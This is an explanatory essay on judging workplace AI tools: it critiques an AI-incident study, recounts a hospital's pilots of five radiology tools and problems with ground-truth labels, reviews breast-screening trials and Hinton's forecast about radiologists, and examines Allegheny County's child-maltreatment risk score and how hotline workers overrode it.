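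Precision is hard to use as an explanation for an incident, because nearly any wrong answer that causes trouble can be called imprecise, and few workers would ask for less precision. The finding therefore comes close to saying that many incidents involve errors and that workers prefer correct answers. This may also be why the mismatches mostly ran in one direction. The study found no incidents in which a system was too easy to understand or too open to challenge.

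In the legal cases, one failure can count under several traits. A South African legal team used a tool called Legal Genius, which produced non-existent case law for an urgent court filing. Across the incidents that involved gathering and analysing legal research, the model rated the AI too imaginative in 93 per cent and too basic in 80 per cent. An invented case can be both. No lawyer wants an invented case, so a theory of mismatched traits isn't needed to explain why it caused trouble.

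The researchers checked the model's coding against their own using Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 0 is what chance would produce and 1 is perfect agreement. In identifying workplace incidents, the model first scored 0.66 against the researchers' agreed answers. After they studied its errors and revised the instructions, it scored 0.85 on the same 100 incidents. A similar revision raised the score for identifying tasks from 0.76 to 0.97. Scores on incidents that guided the revisions probably overstate how well the model did on new ones.

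The score for the traits was 0.90, but for these the researchers were marking whether they agreed with answers the model had already given. People are more likely to accept a plausible answer they are shown than to arrive at it on their own. Even if the researchers and the model agree completely about what a news report implies, both can be wrong about what would have happened with a different system. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't establish causes as a controlled experiment could, and that the database mostly covers newsworthy harms in the United States.

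The study also doesn't compare incidents with uneventful use. If workers routinely use systems that are too basic or too fast without incident, these traits may have little to do with what goes wrong. A follow-up study could sample the same tasks on ordinary days and have coders judge the system's traits without knowing whether an incident followed.

The attribution to developers is weaker still. The paper refers to traits that developers had "deliberately designed", but the people in the survey did not design the systems in the incidents. Their preferences stand in for the intentions of engineers at Amazon, Legal Genius and elsewhere. Even if the two groups matched perfectly, the survey would not show that the traits were deliberate, because a developer who says that a legal tool should "be imaginative and bring new ideas" is not asking it to invent court cases.

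The researchers treated a gap of more than half a point between the two groups' ratings, on a scale from 1 to 5, as meaningful. That is a small gap given how much members of the same group disagreed. In the figures from Ranjit and colleagues, two developers who rated the same task differed by about 1.3 points on average, and two workers by about one point. At least three workers and an average of between eleven and twelve developers rated each task. If three workers and eleven developers rated a task and their ratings followed a bell curve, roughly two in five comparisons would show a gap of more than half a point in either direction, even if the groups as a whole wanted exactly the same thing. More workers per task would reduce this share.

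The two surveys' figures suggest that people in technical jobs and people who do a task sometimes want different things from an AI system, and that reports of workplace incidents often describe systems with traits workers say they do not want. A company could take this as a reason to ask its staff about a tool before buying it. The figures do not show that mismatched traits caused 83.6 per cent of the incidents, nor do they show how often the developers of those systems misunderstood the work.

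Individual incidents are sometimes better evidence about developers than the percentages. Amazon's system for managing its Flex delivery drivers based dismissals mainly on punctuality, and it penalised drivers for delays caused by traffic, weather and difficult routes. De Miguel Velázquez and colleagues quote an engineer on the system who said people at Amazon thought its "benefits far outweigh the collateral damage". The engineer knew that the system was harming some drivers. Better information about the drivers' work might not have changed the design, because the company had already decided that the harm was worth it.

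## Five radiology tools tested in one hospital

A hospital can learn a lot about an AI tool by trying it on its own patients before adopting it. Lebovitz and colleagues watched a large American hospital, which they call Urbanside, do this from January to November 2019. Its radiology department, whose doctors diagnose patients from X-rays and other scans, was considering five tools. Most of the 23 managers who assessed them also read scans daily or weekly, so they knew the work far better than most buyers do. The researchers observed 31 evaluation meetings and held 22 interviews.

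The bone age tool estimated the age of a child's skeleton from an X-ray of the hand, to help doctors manage growth disorders. The chest triage tool moved urgent chest X-rays up the queue. Another tool outlined brain tumours on MRI scans so that doctors could measure their volume. The mammography tool marked areas that looked malignant on a breast X-ray, and the ultrasound tool classified breast lumps that a doctor had already marked.

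All five tools had impressive published scores. The hospital then ran its own pilots, for which managers chose local experts to supply most of the ground truth labels.

| Tool | Published score | Developers' labels | Hospital's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | 0.989 | Average of three children's radiologists | Average of two children's radiologists |
| Chest triage | 0.90 to 0.97 for 13 diseases, 0.85 for one | Four radiologists | Consensus of two chest radiologists |
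| Brain tumour outlines | 0.79, 0.84 and 0.91 for three regions | Outlines by one of four experts, revised by a specialist | Outlines by one specialist |
| Mammography | 0.93 | Biopsies | One radiologist in most cases |
| Breast ultrasound | 0.88 | Biopsies, or a doctor's diagnosis a year later | One radiologist in most cases |

### What the scores measured

The brain tumour scores measure how well two outlines overlap. The other scores are AUCs. An AUC is the chance that a tool ranks a patient labelled as ill above one labelled as healthy.

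Suppose a tool scores seven X-rays. The three labelled abnormal get 90, 70 and 40, and the four labelled normal get 60, 30, 20 and 10. There are twelve ways to pair an abnormal X-ray with a normal one. The abnormal one scores higher in eleven of them, all except the pair with 40 and 60, so the AUC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

To use the tool, the hospital must also choose a threshold. If the tool flags every X-ray that scores above 65, it catches two of the three abnormal ones and raises no false alarms. If it flags everything above 35, it catches all three, along with one normal X-ray. The AUC is the same in both cases, so a buyer can't use it to predict whether the tool will miss illness or waste time on false alarms. One Urbanside manager asked colleagues whether they would prefer a model that found every disease but raised many false alarms.

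The managers had good reason to take AUCs seriously, since radiologists had used them for decades to judge scanners and other equipment. They also asked who had made the labels. A manager assessing the bone age tool wanted to know whether the labels came from radiologists who had read thousands of these X-rays or from college students who had just learned to read them.

### The pilots and the search for reasons

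None of the tools met the managers' expectations. The brain tumour tool was the most obvious failure. "The segmentation is atrocious! It takes half the scalp with it," said one manager, who added that the outline missed important parts of the tumour. Lebovitz and colleagues mainly report reactions like this rather than scores, so it is hard to tell how far each tool fell short. Their later article for managers, *The No. 1 Question to Ask When Evaluating AI Tools* in MIT Sloan Management Review, makes the slightly more limited claim that several of the five did extremely poorly.

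One possible reason was that Urbanside's scans differed from those the developers had used. The developers had trained the brain tumour tool on clean, research-grade images, and ordinary hospital scans are messier. In a more recent experiment, reported in *Limitations of Public Chest Radiography Datasets for Artificial Intelligence*, Rafferty and Rajan (2025) trained seven models on chest X-rays from a Boston hospital. The AUCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89 on new X-rays from the same hospital, but only from 0.50 to 0.58 on X-rays from Stanford, which is hardly better than chance.

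That was one of the worst combinations they tried. Models trained on Spanish X-rays still scored 0.81–0.83 on a collection from Maryland, down from 0.92–0.94. Rafferty and Rajan also trained a model to identify which of four collections an X-ray came from, and it was nearly always right. A model can therefore pick up traces of the scanner, the processing or the text printed on the image, which may help it predict labels at one hospital but mislead it at another.

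Urbanside's managers also wondered whether the bone age tool had been trained on a different standard from theirs. Doctors estimate bone age by comparing a child's X-ray with images in an atlas, but they don't all use the same atlas or method. Two competent doctors can therefore give different ages for the same hand, and a tool trained on one doctor's estimates would look inaccurate to the other.

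The managers then examined their own labels. They projected one of the hospital's brain tumour outlines onto a screen and found patchy areas in the middle of it. As they debated it, they described quite different ways of drawing the same tumour. One manager concluded that the outline met the hospital's protocol but that the protocol might be poor. A manager working on the bone age tool admitted having no idea how good the department's experts were.

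Some of the choices behind a label have little to do with medical accuracy. For the chest triage pilot, managers reclassified enlarged hearts from "abnormal" to "normal", which changed how many patients the tool would move up the queue. Högberg, Johnson and Wagstaff (2026) argue in *Position* that every set of ground truth labels results from such decisions, and that machine learning still has no standard way to document them. In one of their examples, a model classified the surface of Mars into 14 types of terrain with 74 per cent accuracy. Researchers then merged the labels into five broader types and trained a new model, which was 92 per cent accurate. The new model is an improvement only if the people planning a landing don't need to tell the 14 types apart.

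### What the radiologists consulted

The mammography tool received a single mammogram. A radiologist would also look at the patient's earlier mammograms, because a spot that has not changed for years is usually less worrying than a new one. Radiologists regard failing to check earlier mammograms as malpractice.

The managers discovered that the radiologists who read mammograms for the developers' study had also worked without the earlier images, because the developers wanted to give the people and the model the same information. One manager accepted that the comparison was controlled but said it was "not even close to real practice". Lebovitz and colleagues describe these radiologists as the source of the labels, although their own summary of the tool lists biopsies as the source. If the radiologists instead supplied the human scores, the problem lies in the comparison. The developers reported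 an AUC 0.11 higher for the tool than for the radiologists, who would have been working without information they normally use.

The ultrasound tool received even less information. A doctor had to find the lump and draw a box around it in two views, so the tool could not help with finding it and only classified what was in the boxes. A radiologist would often compare the lump with its appearance on a mammogram, and could order an MRI scan or a biopsy if still unsure. The managers complained that the tool did not use important clinical information about the patient.

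Lebovitz and colleagues conclude that the tools captured the experts' know-what without their know-how. This explains the breast tools better than the brain tumour tool, which drew outlines around the scalp. Some of the missing know-how would have been fairly easy to supply. Hospitals keep earlier mammograms on file, and a developer who knew that radiologists relied on them could have built a model that used them too. Knowing when a biopsy is worth the distress it causes is harder to put into a dataset.

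In the pilots of the breast tools, the hospital judged most cases against one radiologist's opinion, while the developers had mostly checked the tools' answers against biopsies. When the tool and the radiologist disagreed, there was often no way to find out which was right. The manager who described the mammography results said the model was wrong in many cases and the radiologist was wrong in many. A hospital that tests a tool against weaker labels than the developer used may blame the tool for the radiologist's mistakes.

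Urbanside went ahead with the tools for bone age, brain tumour outlines and chest triage. The managers still didn't know how accurate these were, but they thought the risks were acceptable. One called the existing way of measuring brain tumours "horrible" and thought almost anything would be better. Chest triage only changed the order in which radiologists read the X-rays, so the managers could tolerate some false alarms as long as it did not miss urgent cases. The two breast tools stalled, even though their developers had the most reliable labels. The managers saw no clear benefit in them, and drawing boxes for the ultrasound tool took extra time.

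### How wrong labels distort a score

Lebovitz and colleagues cite research that found diagnostic errors in 10 to 20 per cent of cases. Suppose radiologists label 100 X-rays "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia" and get 85 right, and a tool's answers match 95 of the labels. The developer might advertise the tool as 95 per cent accurate, but its true accuracy is between 80 and 90 per cent.

The tool differs from the labels on five X-rays. Each X-ray has only two possible answers, so the tool is right whenever it differs from a wrong label. If all five of those labels are correct, the tool gets 80 of the 85 correctly labelled X-rays right and repeats all 15 of the radiologists' errors. If all five are wrong, it gets 90 X-rays right, the 85 with correct labels and the five where it differs. In general, if *k* of the five labels are wrong, the tool gets 80 + 2*k* X-rays right.

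If the differences were unrelated to whether the label was correct, *k* would average 0.75 and the tool's accuracy would be about 81.5 per cent. A tool that had learned the radiologists' habits could be less accurate, because it would tend to make the same mistakes.

A tool that was right about every X-ray would match only 85 of the labels, so it would score lower than the one that matched 95. Better labels narrow the range of possible accuracy. If 97 of the labels were correct, a tool that matched 95 would have a true accuracy between 92 and 98 per cent.

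Labels in widely used datasets can be well below 85 per cent accurate. Rafferty and Rajan asked two radiologists to check labels in MIMIC-CXR and CheXpert, the Boston and Stanford collections, which together contain about 600,000 chest X-rays. Each radiologist reviewed 120 images from each collection and accepted 49 to 59 per cent of the labels. They accepted most of the "no finding" labels, but only 15 to 40 per cent of the lung cancer labels.

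These figures overstate the share of bad labels in the collections as a whole, because the sample contained the same number of images for each of six labels, while "no finding" is much more common than most of the others. Weighting each label by its frequency in the data that Rafferty and Rajan used for training and testing gives an acceptance rate of about 70 per cent for MIMIC-CXR and 56 per cent for CheXpert. These estimates are rough because the sample had only 20 images per label.

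Most of the errors came from the program that produced the labels, which searched radiologists' written reports for signs of each disease and often misread them. They had little to do with the uncertainty that troubled Urbanside's managers. In one case, a radiologist reported no definite sign of pneumonia, but the program labelled the X-ray "pneumonia". When a reviewer rejected a label, the original report usually supported the reviewer (in 61 of 71 images from MIMIC-CXR and 64 of 70 from CheXpert), so the developers had lost the radiologist's expertise by converting the report into a label.

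Some uncertainty remains even when doctors do the labelling. The two reviewers disagreed about whether to accept the label on roughly one image in five. In *The Illusion of AI Expertise Under Uncertainty*, Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2026) worked out how such disagreement affects a comparison between experts and AI. Suppose that five radiologists vote on each X-ray and the majority answer becomes the label. On X-rays where they split three to two, another radiologist of the same ability should match the label about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for someone tossing a coin. On X-rays where nine in ten radiologists would agree, the radiologist should match it 90 per cent of the time, and the coin-tosser still only 50. Experts therefore look little better than guessers on a test made up of disputed cases.

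They checked this on 500 X-rays from CheXpert that five radiologists had labelled independently. Three other radiologists matched the label 95 per cent of the time when the five agreed, and 63 per cent when they split three to two. The researchers also tested GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3, general-purpose models that newer versions have since replaced. One task was to spot medical devices in the image, which they scored using F1, a measure that combines the share of real cases found with the share of positive answers that are correct. On the clear cases, the radiologists scored 0.98 and both models scored more than 0.22 lower. On the disputed cases, the radiologists fell to 0.72 and the models scored about 0.76.

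An average over all the X-rays would have hidden the models' failures on the clear cases. Elangovan and colleagues therefore recommend reporting results separately for clear and disputed cases. But most radiologists can agree and still be wrong. If one radiologist in five spots a faint cancer, this method treats the other four as correct.

### A firmer standard in breast screening

In breast screening, researchers can wait and see who turns out to have cancer. The Swedish MASAI trial did this with 105,934 women, randomly assigned to screening with or without AI. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues (2026) published the final results in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*. They counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a screening that found nothing and before the next one is due, or within two years if no further screening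 is scheduled.

Normally, two radiologists read each mammogram. In the AI group, software first gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read those that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*, a study of Norwegian screening data. Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening* reports that this cut the number of readings by 44 per cent. The software also marked suspicious areas for the radiologists to examine.

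There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women in the AI group and 1.76 in the other group. The difference could easily be due to chance. The researchers had decided in advance that AI would pass if they could rule out an increase of more than 20 per cent in the interval cancer rate. The results were compatible with anything from a 35 per cent decrease to an 18 per cent increase, so it passed. The trial is good evidence that replacing many second readings with AI does not lead to many more missed cancers, but it did not establish that AI leads to fewer.

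Screening with AI also found more cancers, 6.4 per 1,000 women compared with 5.0 without it, according to *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*, a position paper by an expert panel. Sensitivity, the share of all known cancers that screening caught, was about 80.5 per cent with AI (6.4 divided by the sum of 6.4 and 1.55) and 73.8 per cent without it. False alarms did not increase, as 98.5 per cent of women without cancer correctly got the all-clear in both groups.

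Screening with AI found 1.4 more cancers per 1,000 women, but interval cancers fell by only 0.2 per 1,000. Most of the extra cancers would therefore not have been found before the next screening. Finding them early may save lives, but some might never have caused harm. The expert panel thinks the benefit is probably real, because most of the extra cancers were small, invasive and had not spread to the lymph nodes. It will take longer to find out whether fewer women die.

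Interval cancers are also an imperfect measure of how well anyone reads a mammogram. In *Retrospective evaluation of interval breast cancer screening mammograms by radiologists and AI*, Subelack, Morant and colleagues (2025) re-examined the earlier mammograms of 119 Swiss women with interval cancers. In 82 cases, radiologists could see no sign of cancer even in retrospect. Some of those tumours may have been too small to see or may not have existed yet, so missing them was not a reader's mistake. Interval cancer counts still allow a fair comparison between the two groups in a randomised trial, because cancers that could not be seen at screening should be about equally common in each.

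Results from routine screening are consistent with this. *Over-detection and over-surveillance in breast screening* describes a German study of 463,094 women in which radiologists found 6.7 cancers per 1,000 women screened with AI and 5.7 per 1,000 screened without it. They recalled women for further tests at about the same rate in both groups. The women were not assigned at random, so other differences between the groups may explain part of the gap.

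The AUCs have hardly changed since 2019. In the Norwegian study, a commercial model had an AUC of 0.928, counting both cancers found at screening and interval cancers. The developers of Urbanside's mammography tool had claimed 0.93. The two figures aren't strictly comparable because they come from different patients. However, buyers can now see how breast screening tools perform when radiologists use them in ordinary clinics, which Urbanside's managers could not.

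### The forecast that radiologists would not be needed

In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the neural networks that all of these tools use, said that people should stop training radiologists. He thought it "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or ten at most (Quiroz-Gutierrez, *A decade after the ‘Godfather of AI’ said radiologists were obsolete*).

The forecast's ten years have passed, and the number of active radiologists in the United States has grown by about 10 per cent, according to Christoph Herpfer, an economist whom Quiroz-Gutierrez interviewed. Employers had 7,469 openings for radiologists in May 2026, and average pay reached $571,000 in 2025. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (Jones, 2026) also mentions a shortage of about 600 imaging technologists in the San Francisco Bay Area. But technologists take the images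 that radiologists interpret, so that shortage does not test the forecast.

About half of radiologists in the United States use AI in some form, according to AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn’t remove risk*. *Training Radiologists in the Age of AI* (Wu, 2026) lists tools that detect abnormalities, measure tumours, move urgent scans up the queue and draft preliminary interpretations. But detection and triage tools can slow radiologists down because someone has to check every flag, Curtis Langlotz, who directs Stanford's centre for AI in medical imaging, told Imaging Technology News (*Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?*, 2026). The Swedish saving came largely from dropping second readings, which a hospital cannot do if only one radiologist reads each scan.

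In 2025 Hinton said that he had been speaking only about image analysis. He was at least partly right about that. Mousa, in *AI isn't replacing radiologists*, notes that a model released in 2017 could already detect pneumonia more accurately than a panel of radiologists. *ESR Essentials*, a set of recommendations from the European Society of Breast Imaging, cites a mammography review in which AI had an average AUC of 0.87 in research tests and radiologists had 0.81. When researchers compared AI with the decisions radiologists had made in real screening, the two did about equally well. One likely reason for the difference is that radiologists in research tests often lack the earlier images and other information they would have at work.

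But Hinton's advice to stop training radiologists follows only if reading images is most of what they do, and he mistook that one task for the whole job. American radiologists spend 36 per cent of their time reading images, according to Slashdot's *AI Isn't Replacing Radiologists*, a summary of Mousa's article. They spend the rest on other work, such as talking to patients and teaching. If AI cut all image reading by the 44 per cent seen in the Swedish trial, it would free about 16 per cent of a radiologist's time, which a growing number of scans could soon use up.

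The growth in the number of radiologists is weaker evidence about what AI can do, because the American public insurers Medicare and Medicaid pay for a scan only if a licensed doctor does the final reading. Hospitals would need radiologists even if software read every image perfectly. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, says AI could already replace a great many radiologists. AuntMinnie's article, an opinion piece with links to a vendor, rejects this. The Swedish trial can't settle the disagreement, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram.

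## The child-maltreatment risk score in Allegheny County

Since August 2016, the people who answer the child-abuse hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, have worked with the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, a program that gives reported families a risk score. Urbanside's managers could try a tool on their own patients and turn it down, but the hotline workers did not have that choice.

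A report usually begins with a phone call from someone such as a teacher or relative. A call screener questions the caller, looks up the family in county databases and recommends whether to "screen in" the report, which means sending a caseworker to investigate, or to screen it out. A supervisor makes the final decision. State law requires an investigation when the caller alleges abuse, such as bodily injury or sexual abuse, so the score can affect the decision only for other reports, which range from a parent's drug use to a child missing school. The county took more than 10,000 such calls in 2016, and some of them reflected poverty rather than abuse, according to the Associated Press (2017). An unnecessary investigation can traumatize a family, but wrongly screening out a report can leave a child in danger.

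### From county records to a score

The county already had a great deal of information about these families. Its data warehouse held more than 640 million records from 29 areas of social services, the Pittsburgh Post-Gazette (2017) reported. Hundreds of items could bear on a single call, too many for a screener to weigh systematically. The first version of the tool condensed them into one number, in steps described by De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, and by Cheng, Stapleton and colleagues (2022), in *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*:

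1. The program collects records on the children and adults named in the report, including earlier reports, criminal history, public mental health care and welfare benefits.
2. For each child, one model estimates the chance that the county will remove the child from home within two years if it investigates. Another estimates the chance that someone will report the child again within two years if it doesn't.
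3. The program turns each estimate into a score from 1 to 20 by ranking it. A 20 means that the estimate is in the highest twentieth.
4. It displays only the highest score, across both models and all the children in the report.
5. If any child scores 18 or more for removal, it displays "mandatory screen-in" instead. A supervisor can override this but has to document the reasons.

The developers trained both models on reports from April 2010 to July 2014. In late 2018 the county introduced a second version, which predicts only removal. It no longer uses welfare benefits but does use birth records and the broad type of allegation, such as "neglect" or "parent/child conflict".

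The program labels scores of 15 or more as high risk. Each score covers an equal share of the estimates, so about 30 per cent of estimates should fall in that range, but about 60 per cent of the children in Cheng and colleagues' data did. One likely reason is that the program displays the highest score it calculates for a family, and the first version calculated six scores for a family with three children.

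### Removal within two years and danger now

Screeners mainly try to find out whether a child is safe now. They ask callers whether there is food in the fridge, whether the children have sheets on their beds and whether the parents have problems with drugs or alcohol. In their paper on devalued work, Kawakami and colleagues write that the tool's two-year target conflicts with screeners' training and legal duty to base decisions on immediate risk to the child.

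Suppose a school reports that Daniel, 15, has missed a month of classes. His parents reported each other to the hotline five times during their divorce, his mother once had treatment for addiction, and his father has a criminal record. The program finds all of this and displays a score of 19. The screener learns from the school that Daniel has enough to eat and isn't afraid of anyone at home, and that his mother has been sober for nine years. She recommends screening out the report. A year later Daniel quarrels with his mother and refuses to go home, and a court places him in foster care.

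The program's prediction came true, but the screener was not wrong either. Daniel was in no danger on the day of the call, and a caseworker who visited that week would have found no threat to him.

The score can also be low when the screener thinks a case is urgent. If a neighbour reports that the toddler next door spent last night alone, the screener will want someone to visit at once. But if the parents have private health insurance, no criminal record and no earlier reports against them, the program has little data about the family and may display a 3.

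Removal is an imperfect measure of maltreatment, even over two years. Some screeners told Cheng and colleagues that children often enter foster care because of family conflict rather than abuse, though the researchers did not check this against the records. Removal also depends on the county's own actions. One screener pointed out that an investigation makes removal more likely because "we're the only ones that can remove the children". But Cheng and colleagues also cite research by the tool's developers, which found that children with higher scores on the second version had higher rates of hospital treatment for injuries. The score therefore seems to provide some information about physical harm, even though the developers did not train the model to predict it.

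The developers knew that screeners concentrated on the present, and they chose a two-year target to make them consider the longer term as well. In 2018 a deputy director of the county's human services department complained that screeners wanted to focus on "the immediate allegation, not the child's future risk". The choice of target therefore partly reflected a disagreement about what screening is for, and an agency may reasonably want its staff to think further ahead. But someone then has to tell them how a two-year risk of removal should affect the decision about today's call. Even workers who liked the idea of considering long-term risk did not know how they were supposed to do it.

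### What the workers knew and what the county told them

This confusion came up during two visits to the hotline office in July 2021, which Kawakami, Sivaraman and colleagues describe in *Improving Human-AI Partnerships in Child Welfare* (2022). They spent about 37.5 hours on observation and interviews with nine screeners and four supervisors. They watched the screeners take 32 calls, seven of which led to a recommendation made with the tool, and watched two supervisors make 14 decisions in an hour and a half.

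The tool was almost five years old by then. According to the paper on devalued work, its creators had collected workers' views only after building the model, and had used surveys to confirm that workers understood a brief training session. The surveys gave workers little room to comment on what the model should predict. The county did respond to one of the workers' wishes by adding the type of allegation in 2018.

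Workers often had information that the program lacked. In one case, they attributed a high score to a father who had been wrongly included in the data. The screener knew he was in jail and had no contact with the child, and there was no other sign of immediate danger, so they overrode the score. In another case, the score was low, but the caller gave worrying details about a relative who was visiting the child. The program had no record of the visit, and the workers screened the report in.

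Cheng and colleagues, who drew on the same visits, describe a report about a child who was already in detention. A judge had asked the county to look into the family, which had used public mental health services more than 50 times. The screener predicted a high score, and the program displayed a 20, but the screener still wanted to screen out the report because the state already had custody of the child.

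A developer could add some of this information, for example with a field for whether a parent has contact with the child. What a screener infers from a conversation would be harder to add. Parents in custody disputes sometimes report each other repeatedly, and earlier reports count as a sign of risk in the model. A screener who has spoken to both parents may conclude that the latest call is retaliation, though she may be wrong, since an angry parent can make a true report.

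Workers understood the program less well than they understood the families. Many believed that the score rises with the number of people in a report. Additional parents and alleged perpetrators do raise it, but additional children lower it. One screener said that the allegations had no effect, then saw the score rise after new allegations were added to an old case. A supervisor blamed welfare benefits, which the model had stopped using in 2018.

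The county had told workers little about how the model worked because it feared they would adjust their entries to get the score they wanted. One worker did admit to holding back when entering allegations that might raise the score unfairly. But workers still formed theories about the model. They bet on what the score would be, and some ran the program with and without a family member to see what changed. They relied on these theories when deciding whether a score was too high.

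Supervisors who overrode a mandatory screen-in had to type in their reasons. Workers were also meant to use the text box to report faulty scores, but they often heard nothing back. When replies did come, some workers found them dismissive or even hostile. One recalled being told that the workers did not understand algorithms, and getting explanations of "why the score is actually right". If a screener writes that the father is in jail and never sees the child, explaining how the model weighs criminal records does not address her objection. Some workers stopped giving feedback. Kawakami and colleagues report the workers' account of these exchanges, not the replies themselves, so the county's staff might describe them differently.

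Workers also felt pressure not to disagree with the score too often. An internal analytics team held monthly meetings about how frequently they overrode mandatory screen-ins. The workers did not know whether there was a limit, but sensed that they had exceeded it in some months. Some admitted occasionally following a score against their own judgement. One screener told the researchers that the score had never changed a recommendation. But during the visit, the same screener switched from screening out to screening in after seeing a high score that was outside the mandatory range, and explained, "I have to recommend it".

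Caseworkers do not see the score, and some complained to a supervisor about being sent on investigations that seemed pointless. Workers believed they disagreed with the tool less than they once had, partly because they no longer expected their objections to change it. An administrator who saw overrides falling could easily conclude that the scores had improved.

Some workers found the tool useful. All four supervisors and some of the screeners used the score when they were unsure what to do. One screener thought it could help with reports of a dirty house, where it is hard to separate danger from a personal dislike of mess. Another thought decisions had become a little more consistent. Scores from 10 to 14 were the least useful, and workers generally disregarded them.

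Caseworkers in Douglas County, Colorado, reacted similarly to a similar tool. In *How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues (2026) studied verbatim transcripts of the caseworkers' discussions. The caseworkers paid attention to very high and very low scores, ignored those in the middle, and seldom changed a decision to match the score. They criticised the algorithm for relying too much on historical data and lacking context, but showed no sign of opposing algorithms on principle. This makes it less likely that the complaints in Allegheny County came from one unhappy office or from a general dislike of computers.

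### Decisions made with faulty scores

The thirteen workers' explanations for overriding scores don't show whether the overrides are right. De-Arteaga and colleagues could test this because the tool had malfunctioned. From the tool's launch in August 2016 until December 2017, some database queries returned zeros in place of the true values, so the program sometimes displayed the wrong score. Most of these scores were close to the correct ones, but some were far off. The researchers compared the displayed scores with ones recalculated later from the correct data. After removing reports on which workers had no discretion, they had 27,575 records of children from 11,802 reports.

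Workers treated families with the same displayed score differently, so they were not following the display blindly. Among children with a displayed score of 11 to 15, workers screened in almost 60 per cent of those whose correct score was higher, compared with about 30 per cent of the others.

Workers were not as good at catching scores that were too high, though this showed clearly only at the top of the scale. They screened in 66 per cent of all the cases that the program displayed as mandatory, and 57 per cent of those it had made mandatory by mistake. They overrode many of the mistaken orders but still sent a caseworker to more than half of those families.

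The caseworkers' later decisions give some idea of whether the screeners chose well. After an investigation, a caseworker decides whether to open a case and provide services. Among children with displayed scores of 11 to 15 whom screeners sent for investigation, caseworkers opened cases for more than half of those whose displayed scores were too low, and for 15 per cent of the others. This check is only partly independent, because caseworkers can also see a family's history, and it leaves out every family that the screeners chose not to investigate.

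The overrides were clearly informative, but the study could not show how much of that information came from the screeners' conversations with callers. A "wrong" score means one that differs from what the program would have displayed with correct data, and much of the missing data was still in the county's databases, where screeners could look it up. They had also learned to read these records before the tool existed, so newer staff might not do as well. The study is good evidence that experienced workers can protect families from a malfunctioning program, but it does not show whether they improve on one that is working properly.

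It also complicates the argument that the records are too large for people to use. Screeners found enough in the records or the calls to notice that many of the low scores could not be right. However, before the tool was introduced, they screened in only 58 per cent of the cases for which it would have made screening in mandatory. Afterwards they screened in 71 per cent. Either they had been overlooking some of the history in the records or they had given it less weight than the model did.

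### Racial disparity with and without the workers

Cheng and colleagues compared the workers' decisions with a hypothetical policy in which the program decided alone, screening in every child who scored 15 or more and screening out the rest. The county has never proposed this policy, but some critics worry that a government short of money might.

The researchers used reports from August 2016 to May 2018. In April 2022, just before their paper appeared, county staff told them that some of the data had errors, such as identification numbers that did not correctly identify individual children. *Extended Analysis of "How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions"* (Stapleton, Cheng and colleagues, 2022) repeats the calculations with new data from the county. The table shows the percentage of children screened in and the gap in percentage points.

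| Who decided | Black, original data | White, original data | Gap | Black, new data | White, new data | Gap |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Program alone (hypothetical) | 71.0 | 51.0 | 20.0 | 67.9 | 50.0 | 17.9 |
| Workers with the tool | 61.8 | 52.8 | 9.0 | 50.2 | 43.1 | 7.1 |
| Workers before the tool | 52.5 | 41.2 | 11.3 | 50.5 | 42.7 | 7.8 |

In both sets of data, the gap between Black and white children was much smaller under the workers' decisions than it would have been under the program's. Cheng and colleagues also tried other cut-offs from 10 to 20. The program's gap was nearly at its widest at 15, but it was wider than the workers' gap at every cut-off they tried.

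A smaller gap does not necessarily mean that the workers corrected the program's mistakes, because random disagreement would also have narrowed it. The totals in the original data imply that workers reversed about 36 per cent of the program's recommendations. Suppose they had chosen which ones to reverse by drawing lots. They would have kept 64 per cent of the decisions to screen in and reversed 36 per cent of the decisions to screen out:

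- Black children: 0.64 × 71 + 0.36 × 29 = 55.9 per cent screened in
- White children: 0.64 × 51 + 0.36 × 49 = 50.3 per cent screened in

The gap would have been 5.6 points, smaller than the 9 points the workers achieved. The comparison is therefore a strong argument against letting the program decide alone if the aim is more similar rates for Black and white families, but it is weak evidence that the overrides were well judged. The workers' responses to the faulty scores are better evidence of good judgment, because workers disagreed with the program more often when it had underestimated the risk.

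The interviews suggest that workers had reasons for disagreeing with the tool. They thought it gave too much weight to a family's involvement with public services and the courts, which is more common among Black families. Five screeners said they also allowed for racial bias in who gets reported. One of the reports during the visits concerned a 15-year-old boy who needed nine root canals and had not seen a dentist for five years. The screener believed the dentist had never reported the family because the boy was white.

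Most of the workers were not trying to close the gap, and a gap can be justified if children in one group are in greater danger. Cheng and colleagues had no independent measure of danger, so they could not tell how much of the gap was justified.

Stapleton and colleagues compared accuracy using the outcomes that the county records. They counted a decision to screen in as correct if the county removed the child from home within two years or someone reported the child again within two months. They counted a decision to screen out as correct if neither happened. In the original data, the tool alone was right for 51.0 per cent of children, and workers using it were right for 46.5 per cent. With the new data, the tool was right for 48.4 per cent and the workers for 50.4 per cent. They concluded that they could no longer say which was more accurate.

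This kind of accuracy is a poor measure of screening because it treats an unnecessary visit as just as bad as a missed child. These figures look terrible for both only because a coin toss would be right half the time. If one child in five were later removed or reported again, a county that investigated nobody would be 80 per cent accurate and would protect no one. The decision can also change the outcome, so a caseworker's visit counts as a mistake when it gets a mother into treatment and her children stay at home.

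### The county's case

The county wanted the tool to make screening more accurate and consistent, according to the Allegheny County Department of Human Services' *Impact Evaluation Summary of the Allegheny Family Screening Tool* (2019). Without it, two screeners with the same caller might look up different records or weigh them differently. The tool always collects the same records and weighs them the same way.

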